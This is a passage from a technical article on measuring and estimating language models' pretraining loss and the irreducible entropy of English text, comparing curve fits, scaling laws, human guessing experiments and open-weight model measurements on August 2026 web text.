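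A break of this kind doesn't prove that the model memorised passages, because the world and its vocabulary also change. *Mind the Gap* (2021) trained 11 models on equally large sets of text, moving the training period back by six months each time, and tested them all on text from 2018 and 2019. The older the training text, the worse the perplexity. *No News is Good News* (2021) found an effect in the other direction too, with models trained on newer web crawls doing worse on news from 2011. Text from after the cutoff is still better for estimating a gap, but events the model couldn't have known about raise the loss on it, and they raise it more for models with older data.

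Old and new texts can also differ in difficulty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues scored five large open-weight models on C4 web text from 2019 and on the August 2026 sample. If leaked copies were the main influence, the older text should have had the lower loss, but all five models had 15 to 18 percent lower loss on the newer text. The researchers note that a lower loss on a different corpus does not by itself establish less memorisation. The newer pages may be easier to predict, perhaps because language models wrote some of them. Each page in the newer sample had to contain a date from summer 2026, but it could still quote older material.

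Comparing models on the same text is much more reliable than judging the absolute level of one model's loss, because the difficulty of the text affects all of them. For example, *XREPOTEST* treats perplexities between 3.5 and 33 as a sign that models had not memorised its code, but a value of 3.5 could come from simple code or from partial memorisation. If one model keeps up with its rivals on old text but falls behind on new text, its loss on the old text is misleadingly low, either because it trained on copies of that text or because it is more familiar with the period.

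### Repeated data, synthetic data and later training

When developers repeat training data, they can detect overfitting from a widening gap between training loss and held-out loss, as the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss improves less or even rises.

Synthetic text, meaning text written by a model, is harder to correct for. It is usually more predictable than human writing, so both its loss and its floor are lower. Subtracting a floor for human text from a training loss on a partly synthetic mixture therefore gives too small a gap. A likely sign of this problem is a training loss well below the same model's loss on human writing about the same subjects. Using a held-out loss on human text avoids both errors.

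Post-training tends to raise the loss on ordinary text because it teaches a model to give the answers people want, which often differ from how a web page would continue. An outsider who scores the assistant instead of the base model will therefore overestimate the gap between the base model's loss and irreducible loss. A sign of this effect is that the assistant answers questions better than its base model but predicts web pages worse.

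Less drastic training can have the same effect. In *zip2zip*, further fine-tuning raised Phi-3-14B's byte-level perplexity on multilingual web pages from 1.82 to 1.86, although a smaller Phi model stayed at 1.88. Even among models labeled "base", losses can come from different stages of training. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base shares its early training with DeepSeek-V3-Base, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured a higher loss for V3.1 on the August 2026 text, 0.539 bits per byte against 0.527.

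### What must accompany a loss

An outsider can convert units afterwards but can't reconstruct how someone else made a measurement. Whoever publishes a loss therefore needs to state:

- the unit, including the base of the logarithm and whether the number is a loss or a perplexity
- the number of tokens and bytes in the scored text
- the text itself, or its sources, languages, share of code and cleaning rules in enough detail to rebuild it
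- when people wrote the text, when the model's training data ends, and how the developer searched for copies
- the maximum context, how the evaluator divided long documents, and which tokens counted towards the average
- whether it is a training or a held-out loss and, for a training loss, the data mixture, the number of passes, the share of synthetic text, any dropout and the stretch of training it averages over
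- the exact checkpoint, and every stage of training that came before it

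## Estimating a loss that was never published

Most closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, have no published loss. An outsider can estimate one by measuring the loss of a similar open-weight model, calculating a loss from the closed model's estimated training compute, or using the token probabilities that some commercial interfaces return.

### Measuring an open-weight model instead

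Anyone can run an open-weight base model on a text of their choice, so the simplest substitute for a closed model's loss is the loss of the best open-weight model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the losses of 77 public checkpoints on the same text to study how much of a model's gap an ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are averaged) can remove.

The text consists of 96 passages from the August 2026 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers kept long English prose that mentioned a date between June and August, and took only one document from each group of web domains to limit differences between publishers. They cut each document to roughly its first 1,000 tokens, which left about 430,000 scored bytes. The results are in nats per byte, and multiplying them by 1.44 gives bits per byte. The table lists the strongest models, including two GLM models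 from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

| Base model | August 2026 text (nats per byte) | August 2026 text (bits per byte) | C4 text from 2019 (nats per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.481 | not measured |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.491 | not measured |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.353 | 0.509 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 0.527 | 0.430 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 0.374 | 0.539 | 0.442 |
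| GLM-4.5-Air-Base | 0.385 | 0.555 | 0.451 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.570 | 0.479 |

The five models measured on both texts rank in the same order on each, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the sample. But 96 passages is a small sample. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared two small models from one family with a larger one, and resampling the documents gave them a 95 percent interval of about ±0.002 nats per byte. The top two models in the table are 0.0065 apart, which is probably a real difference on this kind of text, although unrelated models may vary more from passage to passage than related ones do.

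Those two models swap order in the test with 512 bytes of context (see the previous section), so an outsider using that test would choose a different model as the stand-in. The results also differ much more between the tests than between the models in either test.

How well such a model stands in for a closed one depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. People usually measure this lag as the number of months open-weight models take to match a closed model's benchmark scores. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, noted that the best open-weight models of December 2024, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, did better on benchmarks overall than the original GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so open-weight developers took at most 21 months to pass it. That comparison is now old, and the lag changes with every major release, open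 or closed.

Even an exact figure for today's lag would describe benchmark performance rather than pretraining loss. Benchmark scores come from post-trained models, so a closed model may lead because of its post-training even if its base model predicts ordinary text no better than an open-weight one. Release order can also be a poor guide to loss, since the later of the two DeepSeek-V3 models has the higher loss. The only direct evidence that closed models lead in loss would come from measuring closed and open-weight base models on the same text. The closest thing to this is Microsoft AI's comparison, in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat MAI-Base-1 on all four test sets. On that evidence, Microsoft AI had no lead in pretraining loss. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could well be ahead of DeepSeek, but they have not published a comparison of this kind.

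The table gives a rough idea of how much lower a closed model's loss could be. From DeepSeek-V3-Base to DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the loss fell by 0.032 nats per byte. If a closed base model is ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base by another step of that size, its loss on the August text would be about 0.30 nats per byte. The step could be smaller, because improvements shrink as the loss nears its floor. At 4.8 bytes per token, the range from 0.30 to 0.334 nats per byte is about 0.15 nats per token wide, which is more than the whole gap to the floor that a scaling law gives for a very large model.

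### Reconstructing the loss from compute

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and training data, so outsiders can use one to estimate a loss they cannot measure. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* used a graph based on this idea to compare the benchmark scores of Google's PaLM with the trend from GPT-3. The graph relied on the law of Kaplan and colleagues, and the post called this "pretty shaky" because the Chinchilla results had by then shown that law to be a poor guide to training. The natural replacement is the Chinchilla law.

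The law predicts loss from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Outsiders can sometimes guess N from a model's price and speed. Erdil compared GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 output tokens per second for $10 per million tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo at no more than 55 tokens per second for $30 per million. He also calculated what it would cost to run GPT-4, and smaller versions of it, on Nvidia's H200 chips. He concluded from both that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth of GPT-4's size, and warned that the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

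An outsider can infer little about D from price and speed, however. With an estimate of total training compute, they can instead assume that the developer used the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. This gives the loss of a hypothetical Chinchilla-style model trained with the same compute, sometimes called the Chinchilla-equivalent loss.

Take a closed model whose pretraining an outsider puts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 80 times the figure for MAI-Base-1. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, and with D = 20N this becomes 120N². Therefore

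N = √(5 × 10^26 / 120) ≈ 2.04 × 10^12 parameters

D = 20N ≈ 4.08 × 10^13 tokens

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, which give

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.027 + 0.063 = 1.78 nats per token

Subtracting the floor of 1.69 leaves a gap of 0.09 nats per token, or 5 percent of the loss.

This estimate of how far the closed model is from irreducible loss is circular, because the calculation adds the irreducible loss, E = 1.69, in one step and subtracts it in the next. The remaining 0.09 is the sum of the formula's two penalty terms, which an outsider could have calculated without estimating either the model's loss or the irreducible loss. The gap would still have been 0.09 if E had been 1.2 or 2.5 and the other constants had stayed the same.

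The calculation uses only one number specific to the closed model, its compute, and that number is also an estimate. Two runs that used the same compute would get the same gap, even if one went perfectly and the other went badly wrong. So the method cannot show whether a model's loss stopped following the expected curve.

OpenAI was in a much better position when it predicted GPT-4's loss, because it could use its own smaller models and check the result afterwards. An outsider has to use a formula fitted to another company's models from 2022 and has no measurement to check it against. The outsider also has to extrapolate further. OpenAI predicted across a factor of about 10,000 in compute, while the compute in the example is more than 160,000 times the largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments with fixed compute budgets, which was 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

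The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss (nats per token) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 1.780 | 0.090 |
| Unrounded constants | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 1.775 | 0.082 |
| 70 tokens per parameter | 1.1 trillion | 76 trillion | 1.776 | 0.086 |
| 1,000 tokens per parameter | 0.29 trillion | 289 trillion | 1.778 | 0.088 |
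| A tenth of the compute | 0.65 trillion | 13 trillion | 1.817 | 0.127 |
| Methods worth ten times the compute | as for 5 × 10^27 FLOP | as for 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.754 | 0.064 |

The second row uses more precise constants that Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in the original paper's source files. The data exponent there is 0.2849, which the paper rounds to 0.28. At 41 trillion tokens, that rounding makes the data term about 17 percent too large. The third row is there because Besiroglu and colleagues also calculated that the original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, so the usual assumption of 20 doesn't match the formula in use.

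The predicted loss hardly depends on how the developer divided the compute between model size and training text. This helps because outsiders rarely know the split, and developers often train a smaller model on more text to make it cheaper to run. But the formula assumes that the extra text is new. Hoffmann and colleagues limited their results to models trained on their data no more than once, and 289 trillion tokens is nearly ten times what MAI-Base-1 trained on, even counting repeated text.

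A tenfold error in the compute estimate changes the estimated loss by only about 2 percent, but it changes the estimated gap to irreducible loss by 30 to 40 percent. The reconstruction is therefore less robust for the gap than the small change in loss suggests.

### How wrong the reconstruction can be

The formula can be tested on models whose size, data and loss are all public. The largest of the Delphi models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used as an ensemble has 9.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 160 billion tokens. The original Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 2.15 nats per token for it. Its measured loss on the August 2026 text is 0.446 nats per byte, or 2.20 nats per token with its own tokenizer, which is about 0.04 above the prediction. For the 405-million-parameter Pythia model, trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula predicts 2.42 and the measured loss is 2.76,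 a difference of 0.34.

Both differences reflect changes in the text and the tokenizer as well as any error in the formula. But an outsider estimating a closed model's loss on a particular text has to accept those changes too. An error of 0.04 is small compared with losses above 2, but it is nearly half of the 0.09 gap in the example.

Part of the problem is that the predicted loss applies only to a particular mixture of text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 45 percent filtered web pages, 30 percent books, 10 percent each of C4 and news, 4 percent code and 1 percent Wikipedia, whereas more than half of MAI-Base-1's training text was code. Chinchilla's loss ranged from 0.337 bits per byte on code from GitHub to 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems, so changing the mixture can shift the average by far more than any plausible gap between a model's loss and the irreducible loss.

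The reconstructed loss, like the Chinchilla floor in the previous section, is too high for the August text. At 4.8 bytes per token, 1.78 nats per token is 0.371 nats per byte. If that were the loss on the August text, a closed model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would predict web pages slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3-Base. It is much more likely that 1.78 is not a loss on that text.

Also, the law was fitted to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so it is unclear whether N should be the total or the active parameter count. For MAI-Base-1, the law gives a gap of 0.10 with the total count and 0.17 with the active count.

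Better training methods are harder to allow for. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* cautions about its own graph that, because two years had passed since GPT-3, some algorithmic progress should already have improved PaLM beyond what its scale predicted. Google made a similar point about PaLM 2 in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The largest PaLM 2 model was much smaller than the largest PaLM but used more training compute, and Google credited its performance to careful data selection and more efficient architecture and objectives as well as scale.

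The last row of the table treats such progress as extra compute. This common simplification assumes that new methods don't change E or either exponent, but some probably do. Better data selection changes the text, and therefore E. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to match a larger one, gives the smaller model information that its parameter and token counts don't reflect. Erdil thought that both GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably been trained this way.

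Exponents also seem to differ between model families. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each family, assuming the same floor for all of them, and found that the gap to that floor shrank with size at exponents between 0.19 for Pythia and 0.31 for Delphi. On these fits, ten times as many parameters remove 36 percent of the gap for Pythia and 51 percent for Delphi. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the Delphi models also got more training text as they grew, while all the Pythia models got the same amount. An outsider who applies the Chinchilla exponents to a closed model assumes that its developer's methods scale as DeepMind's did in 2022.

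### Token probabilities from commercial interfaces

Some commercial interfaces officially return the logarithms of token probabilities (logprobs). If an interface returned one for every token of a user's text, the user could calculate the loss on that text by averaging them and reversing the sign, without a scaling law or a stand-in.

Most interfaces do not allow this. Erdil points out that some forms of distillation use a larger model's token probabilities, which gives providers a commercial reason to be careful about exposing them. Access can also differ between models from the same provider, so an outsider has to check the documentation for the exact model.

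More limited access returns probabilities only for the tokens the model generates and a short list of the most likely alternatives. A user can still try to score a text by sending its beginning, requesting one token, looking up the true next token's probability in the list, adding the true token to the text and repeating. This takes one request per token and fails whenever the true token is missing from the list.

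Those missing tokens matter a lot because surprising tokens contribute the most to the loss. Suppose the listed tokens have a total probability of 0.98. A missing token then has a probability of at most 0.02, so its loss is at least 3.9 nats and could be 10 or more. If one token in fifty is missing and each has a true loss of 10 nats, a user who counts each as 3.9 underestimates the average loss by 0.12 nats per token, which is again more than the 0.09 gap in the example.

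Even if commercial interfaces gave complete probabilities, these would mostly come from post-trained models, and post-training changes the probabilities. In the first section's example, a base model that gives the true probabilities for "table", "shelf" and "desk" (0.5, 0.25 and 0.25) has a loss of 1.5 bits and no gap to the irreducible loss. Post-training might then make it favour the most typical answer, so that it gives "table" 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. Its loss on what people write would rise to 2.24 bits, even though it had lost no information about how the sentence can continue.

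Undoing the change would require information that only the developer has. In one standard form of reinforcement learning, the developer raises the probability of responses with a high reward and penalises the model for moving away from the base model. If this training reached its theoretical optimum, the new probability of a response y to a prompt x would be

q_post(y | x) = q_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

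where r is the reward, λ is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

−log q_base = −log q_post + r/λ − log Z

An interface can return only the first term on the right. The reward and the penalty are private, and Z depends on every possible response. Developers also combine several kinds of post-training and don't reach the optimum, so the equation is only an approximation.

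A partial correction is possible. To check whether base models were calibrated, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues adjusted the probability of each model's top token and scaled the others in proportion. In the example, lowering "table" from 0.9 to 0.5 and raising the others from 0.05 to 0.25 each would restore the base model's predictions exactly. Real post-training can also change the order of the other tokens, or which parts of the context the model responds to, and this correction cannot reverse those changes.

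An outsider could also measure how much post-training raised the loss of an open-weight model released in both base and post-trained versions, and subtract that amount from the closed model's loss. This would work only if the two developers' post-training had similar effects, and there is little reason to expect that. The closed model's interface also presents the text as part of a conversation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Kimi-K2-Base without chat formatting, so their results would not be directly comparable with a loss measured through that interface.

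### What the estimates can support

Reconstructing the loss from compute gives a rough value for text like DeepMind's training mixture and a model trained much as DeepMind trained its own. It gives no evidence about how far the model is from irreducible loss.

If a model's interface returns the probability of every token in a chosen text, the loss calculated from those probabilities is probably an upper bound on the base model's loss on that text. This is because post-training usually raises the loss on ordinary writing, though it may not if the developer included similar writing in post-training. If the interface returns only a short list of alternatives for each token, the probabilities give a lower bound on the post-trained model's loss, which does not bound the base model's loss in either direction.

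An open-weight model's measured loss on a text is an upper bound on a closed model's loss if the closed base model predicts the text at least as well. That is a reasonable guess for the largest recent closed models, but it is less safe where a developer has cut back pretraining in favour of post-training. The measured loss is also an upper bound on the irreducible loss, without any assumption about closed models. Apart from sampling error, the irreducible loss of the August 2026 text cannot be above the 0.334 nats per byte that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base achieved, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use that value as the upper end of their range.

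## Estimating the irreducible loss

A measured loss gives only an upper bound on the irreducible loss. To estimate its value, researchers have asked people to predict text, extrapolated the losses of small models, and combined an extrapolation with the lowest loss measured so far. Their estimates for English range from about 0.4 to 1.3 bits per character, which for plain English is nearly the same as bits per byte. Some of that spread is error, and the rest arises because the researchers used different texts and different amounts of context. It isn't obvious that English has a single irreducible loss.

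### Guessing and betting

Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in 1951 with a guessing game. He showed a subject part of a text, had them guess the next character until they got it right, and counted the guesses. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) describes success at this game as essentially what developers now train language models for.

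The guess counts give upper and lower limits on the entropy of the text. Suppose a subject needs one guess for 80 percent of the characters, two for 10 percent and three for the other 10 percent. The list of counts has an entropy of 0.92 bits per character. This is the upper limit, because anyone who guessed in exactly the same way could rebuild the text from the list. Shannon's formula for the lower limit gives 0.48 bits per character. In his experiment, with 100 characters of context, the limits were about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

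However, the lower limit holds only if the subject always guesses the most likely character first, then the next most likely, and so on. Worse guessers need more guesses, which usually raises both limits, so the true entropy can be below the lower limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on the August 2026 web text is 0.48 bits per byte, already below 0.6. This doesn't refute Shannon's result, because the model had far more context than his subjects and predicted a different text, but it does show that the irreducible loss for the web text is below 0.6.

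In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced the guesses with bets. Their subjects divided their money among 27 possible characters (the letters and the space), and the stake on the correct one paid out at 27 times its value. A subject who puts a share b of their money on the correct character multiplies their money by 27b. The growth of the money over a long text therefore gives the average of −log b, which is the same loss used for language models, measured here for a person. Cover and King got about 1.3 bits per character.

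Bets contain more information than guesses because they show how sure the subject was. But a person's loss, like a model's, is only an upper bound on the entropy, and people are slow and rather bad at estimating probabilities. Large models can now score far more text than people can, using far more context, so the human experiments no longer give the tightest bound.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

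Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their losses, so they had no plateau to extrapolate. They based their estimate on a contradiction between their own trends:

1. With well-allocated compute C, the loss falls in proportion to C^−0.050.
2. Most of that compute goes into larger models, so the amount of training text grows only as C^0.26.
3. When text is the limiting factor, the loss falls as D^−0.095. With text growing this slowly, that is only about C^−0.03.
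4. The first trend is steeper, so it must eventually predict a lower loss than the available text allows.

The two trends cross at about 1.7 nats per token, for a model with roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a model of this size, trained on this much data, would have extracted all the reliable information in the text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the text's entropy. They called the numbers highly uncertain because small changes in the exponents could move the crossing by a factor of ten in either direction. Their text had 4.3 characters per token, so 1.7 nats per token is 0.57 bits per character.

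The second step no longer holds, because Hoffmann and colleagues found that training text should grow as fast as the model, or roughly as the square root of compute. The text-limited loss would then fall as C^−0.0475, almost parallel to the first trend. Any crossing would come at much higher compute and a much lower loss, so there is now little reason to treat 1.7 as the entropy of the text.

Henighan and colleagues, who added the constant to the power law, could check their fitted floors (the values of E from a curve fit) by estimating each one twice, from the trend with model size and from the trend with compute. They got 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token for images of 8 by 8 pixels, 2.20 and 2.21 for images of 32 by 32 pixels, and 1.01 and 0.95 for video. But for mathematics problems they got 0.28 and 0.14, and they suspected that a training setting had distorted the compute trend.

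The image values agree so well because the models had almost reached them. The fitted formula puts a billion-parameter model of the smallest images only 0.02 nats per token above the irreducible loss, so estimating that loss requires little extrapolation. The language losses were still falling steeply, so Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful value from the same method.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss for language at 1.69 nats per token, but Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.82 from 240 of the same training runs. Besiroglu's team traced most of the disagreement to a mistake in the original fitting. A fitting program adjusts a formula's constants to reduce the total error and stops when further adjustments bring too little improvement. Hoffmann's team had averaged the error over the runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look hundreds of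 times smaller, so the program stopped before it had found the best constants. Hoffmann's team confirmed this explanation.

The same mistake made the original results look much more precise than they were. To find a margin of error, Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fit on random resamples of the runs, but those fits also stopped early, with the constants still close to their starting values. The resulting interval for the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

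The refit is clearly the better estimate. Its floor has a standard error of 0.03, and the original value is about four standard errors away. But losses read from the colours of a plot are accurate only to about 0.01 nats, and Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very little text per parameter, whose losses were unusually high and did not fit the formula. More importantly, the standard error measures how much the floor would vary with a different sample of runs if the formula were exactly right. It doesn't account for the possibility that the loss follows a different curve beyond the largest run.

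### Why the fitted floor is so uncertain

The colour scale of the Chinchilla plot starts at 2.00 nats per token, so both fitted floors are well below every loss on it. A curve fit can estimate a floor that far below the data only from how quickly the losses flatten out. In the formula, the loss flattens in nearly the same way whether it approaches a high floor quickly or a lower floor slowly.

The table compares two such curves of the form L = E + aC^−b. The first follows the refitted Chinchilla law with 20 tokens per parameter. The second has an E 0.12 nats lower, with a and b chosen so that the two curves agree at 1.2 × 10^20 and 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

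| Compute (FLOP) | Loss with E = 1.82, b = 0.178 | Loss with E = 1.70, b = 0.142 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.530 | 2.530 | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.290 | 2.298 | 0.008 |
| 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.131 | 2.131 | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10^23 | 2.025 | 2.010 | 0.015 |
| 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.955 | 1.923 | 0.032 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.878 | 1.816 | 0.062 |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | 1.700 | 0.117 |

Someone whose runs covered only the first three rows would have to detect a difference of 0.008 nats in the middle, which is smaller than the error in reading values off the Chinchilla plot. More runs and a wider range of compute help, but the curves separate mainly at compute budgets far above those of the fitted runs, where developers have published few usable losses.

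Accurate forecasts don't establish the irreducible loss either. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, fitted this kind of curve to the text losses of models that process both text and images. Their prediction for the loss at five times the largest compute in the fit was off by about 1 percent. That is a good forecast, but the two curves in the table differ by only 0.7 percent at ten times the compute of the third row, so both would have passed the same test. Chen and colleagues don't claim to have found the irreducible loss. They used the same value for both of their model families because the test text was the same, and they call this "a structural assumption".

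Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had the same problem with real data. They trained small models that read text one byte at a time, then fitted formulas with different floors to the losses from 78 combinations of model size and training length. The typical error of the fit was 0.0193 with a floor of 0.593 bits per byte and 0.0200 with a floor of 0.638, so the data hardly favour one floor over the other. When they fitted the floor too, the error fell to 0.0191, but the resulting formula was slightly worse than the one with 0.593 at predicting the losses of model sizes left out of the fit. In a related fit to some of their byte-level models, the lower floor also came with the smaller exponent, 0.187 instead of 0.199.

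### Adding a ceiling from the best model

A measured loss can rule out some of the values that a curve fit allows for the irreducible loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used this to estimate a range for the irreducible loss on the August 2026 web text, the sample on which they also measured the large open-weight models.

They started with 28 groups of smaller models from five families: Pythia, Qwen, Delphi and two DataDecide families trained on different datasets. The models in each group are about the same size. If their predictions are averaged, some of their individual errors cancel, and the loss falls. The researchers measured this part of the loss directly and fitted its decline with model size. They then described a group's average loss as

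L(N) = E + A/N^α + c/N^γ

Averaging removes the last term, and the middle term is the error the models share. A and α can differ between families, but E is the same for every family because they all predict the same text. That left 11 constants to fit to 28 losses.

To find out how well the data determine E, the researchers fixed it at a series of values and refitted the other ten constants each time. The squared error was lowest at 0.317 nats per byte. They kept every value whose squared error was within about 26 percent of that minimum, which gave a range from 0.260 to 0.352.

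The top of that range was impossible because Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already achieved lower losses on the text, 0.340 and 0.334 nats per byte. The researchers therefore cut the range off at DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss. The final range is 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte, or 0.38 to 0.48 bits per byte, with a central value of 0.46 bits per byte.

The upper end of this range is a measurement, while the lower end depends entirely on the formula. A model's loss can show that the irreducible loss is lower than people thought, but never that it is higher.

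Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the result a sensitivity range, not a full margin of error. The range leaves out the choice of passages, the uncertainty in the term for averaging, and any systematic error. None of the fitted models has more than about 14 billion parameters, so the fit extrapolates a long way. The formula also has no term for the amount of training text. All the Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and making them larger would not remove the loss caused by having so little text. The fit may include some of this loss in its estimate of irreducible loss, which would make 0.317 too high.

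An earlier fitted value in the same work shows how easily this can happen. In one comparison of formulas, the researchers used a floor of 0.437 nats per byte for C4, the web text from 2019. But they also measured losses below that floor on C4, including 0.430 for DeepSeek-V3-Base and 0.417 for GLM-4.5-Base. Either the fitted floor was too high, or these models had seen copies of the passages in training. A measured loss is a reliable ceiling on the irreducible loss only if the text is new to the model, which is partly why the researchers chose recent text for their main estimate.

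The table compares the estimates for English. Conversions from nats per token assume 4.8 bytes per token for the two Chinchilla fits and use the measured 4.3 characters per token for Kaplan's.

| Source | Method | Text and context | Published value | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon (1951) | Guessing | Printed English, 100 characters | 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King (1978) | Betting | Printed English | About 1.3 bits per character | 1.3 |
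| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | Crossing of two trends | Web pages, up to 1,024 tokens | 1.7 nats per token | 0.57 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | Curve fit | DeepMind's training mixture | 1.69 nats per token | 0.51 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Corrected curve fit | The same mixture | 1.82 nats per token | 0.55 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) | Curve fit with a measured ceiling | Web pages from August 2026, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.317 (0.260 to 0.334) nats per byte | 0.46 (0.38 to 0.48) |

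The newest estimate is the lowest and the only one checked against a strong model on the same text. The text and the context also changed between estimates, so improving accuracy alone does not explain the downward trend in the table.

### Longer contexts lower the floor

More context never makes an ideal predictor worse, so the irreducible loss falls or stays level as the context grows. If it stopped falling after a short distance, the choice of context length would hardly matter. Shannon thought the entropy per character levelled off at around 100 characters.

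Scheibner and colleagues measured the average loss of four open models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, at each distance from the start of 30,000 long passages from C4. At 100 characters the losses were within Shannon's limits, but they were still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly, although different developers had trained them. Loss on Wikipedia articles also kept falling. Loss on poetry was higher and seemed to reach a plateau, though the researchers followed it for only half as many tokens.

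They also looked for long-range structure without using a model, by counting how often pairs of characters occur a given distance apart. In C4, one character still carried a little information about another thousands of characters away. This information decreased slowly, in proportion to the distance to the power of −0.12.

The entropy per character of English may have no positive floor. Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fit an entropy that falls as one over the square root of the context length. Under this rule, entropy approaches zero as context grows, and going from 100 to 10,000 characters should divide it by ten. Scheibner and colleagues consider a limit of zero consistent with their results, but they measured a much slower decline than the trend at short context lengths would suggest.

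Their experiment can't settle the question. The passages began near the start of a document, so the characters with the most context were also furthest into the page, where the text may be easier to predict for other reasons. The correlations between distant characters may also have a simpler explanation, which the researchers discuss. Each document has its own subject and style, and a reader can identify them more precisely after seeing more of the document. In that case, more context would eventually stop helping, although the researchers calculate that the remaining entropy would have to be less than half a bit per character.

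Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, add another objection. The models had trained on different text from the text they were tested on, so there is no reason to expect their losses to converge to its entropy. Cagnetta and colleagues instead trained models from scratch on two collections, WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and TinyStories (children's stories written by language models), and tested them on the same kind of text. They wrote H_n for the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, and described its decline as

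H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^−γ

where H_∞ is the limit for unlimited context. The exponent γ was 0.265 for WikiText and 0.325 for TinyStories, and models with different architectures gave similar values. An exponent of 0.265 means that doubling the context removes 17 percent of the remaining distance to H_∞. These results come from contexts of at most a few tens of tokens, so they don't establish whether H_∞ is zero.

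Whatever the limit is, a floor for 1,024 tokens of context is too high for a model that can read 262,144. The fitted values reflect this. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a floor of 0.593 bits per byte with only 512 bytes of context, mostly on educational web pages, compared with 0.458 for the August text with up to 1,024 tokens. Part of that difference may come from the different kinds of text.

### The choice of formula and text

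Fitting a different formula to the same losses can also give a very different estimate of the irreducible loss. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of code. Their fit of the Chinchilla formula gave an irreducible loss of 0.219. They also fitted the Farseer law, a more flexible formula in which the benefit of extra training text depends on model size. In that fit, the loss approaches zero as both model and data grow.

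The Farseer law also described the runs slightly better, with an average error of 0.82 percent, compared with 1.03 percent for the Chinchilla formula. As a further test, Luo and colleagues trained three more models with much more compute. The Chinchilla formula predicted losses that were 1.7 to 3.5 percent too high, while the Farseer predictions were within about 1 percent. The lowest of the three losses was 0.254, of which 86 percent was irreducible according to the Chinchilla formula and none according to the Farseer law.

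The consistent overestimates suggest that 0.219 is too high for this code. But zero isn't credible either, because even an ideal predictor couldn't foresee every variable name, comment and design decision. Luo and colleagues read too much into the formula's behaviour at infinity when they suggest that scaling may have no theoretical ceiling. The formulas already disagree for a 3.8-billion-parameter model with unlimited code, where the Chinchilla fit gives a loss of 0.231 and the Farseer fit gives 0.176. The Farseer law predicts better at scales the experiments can reach, which is a good reason to use it for planning the next run, but not for believing its limit.

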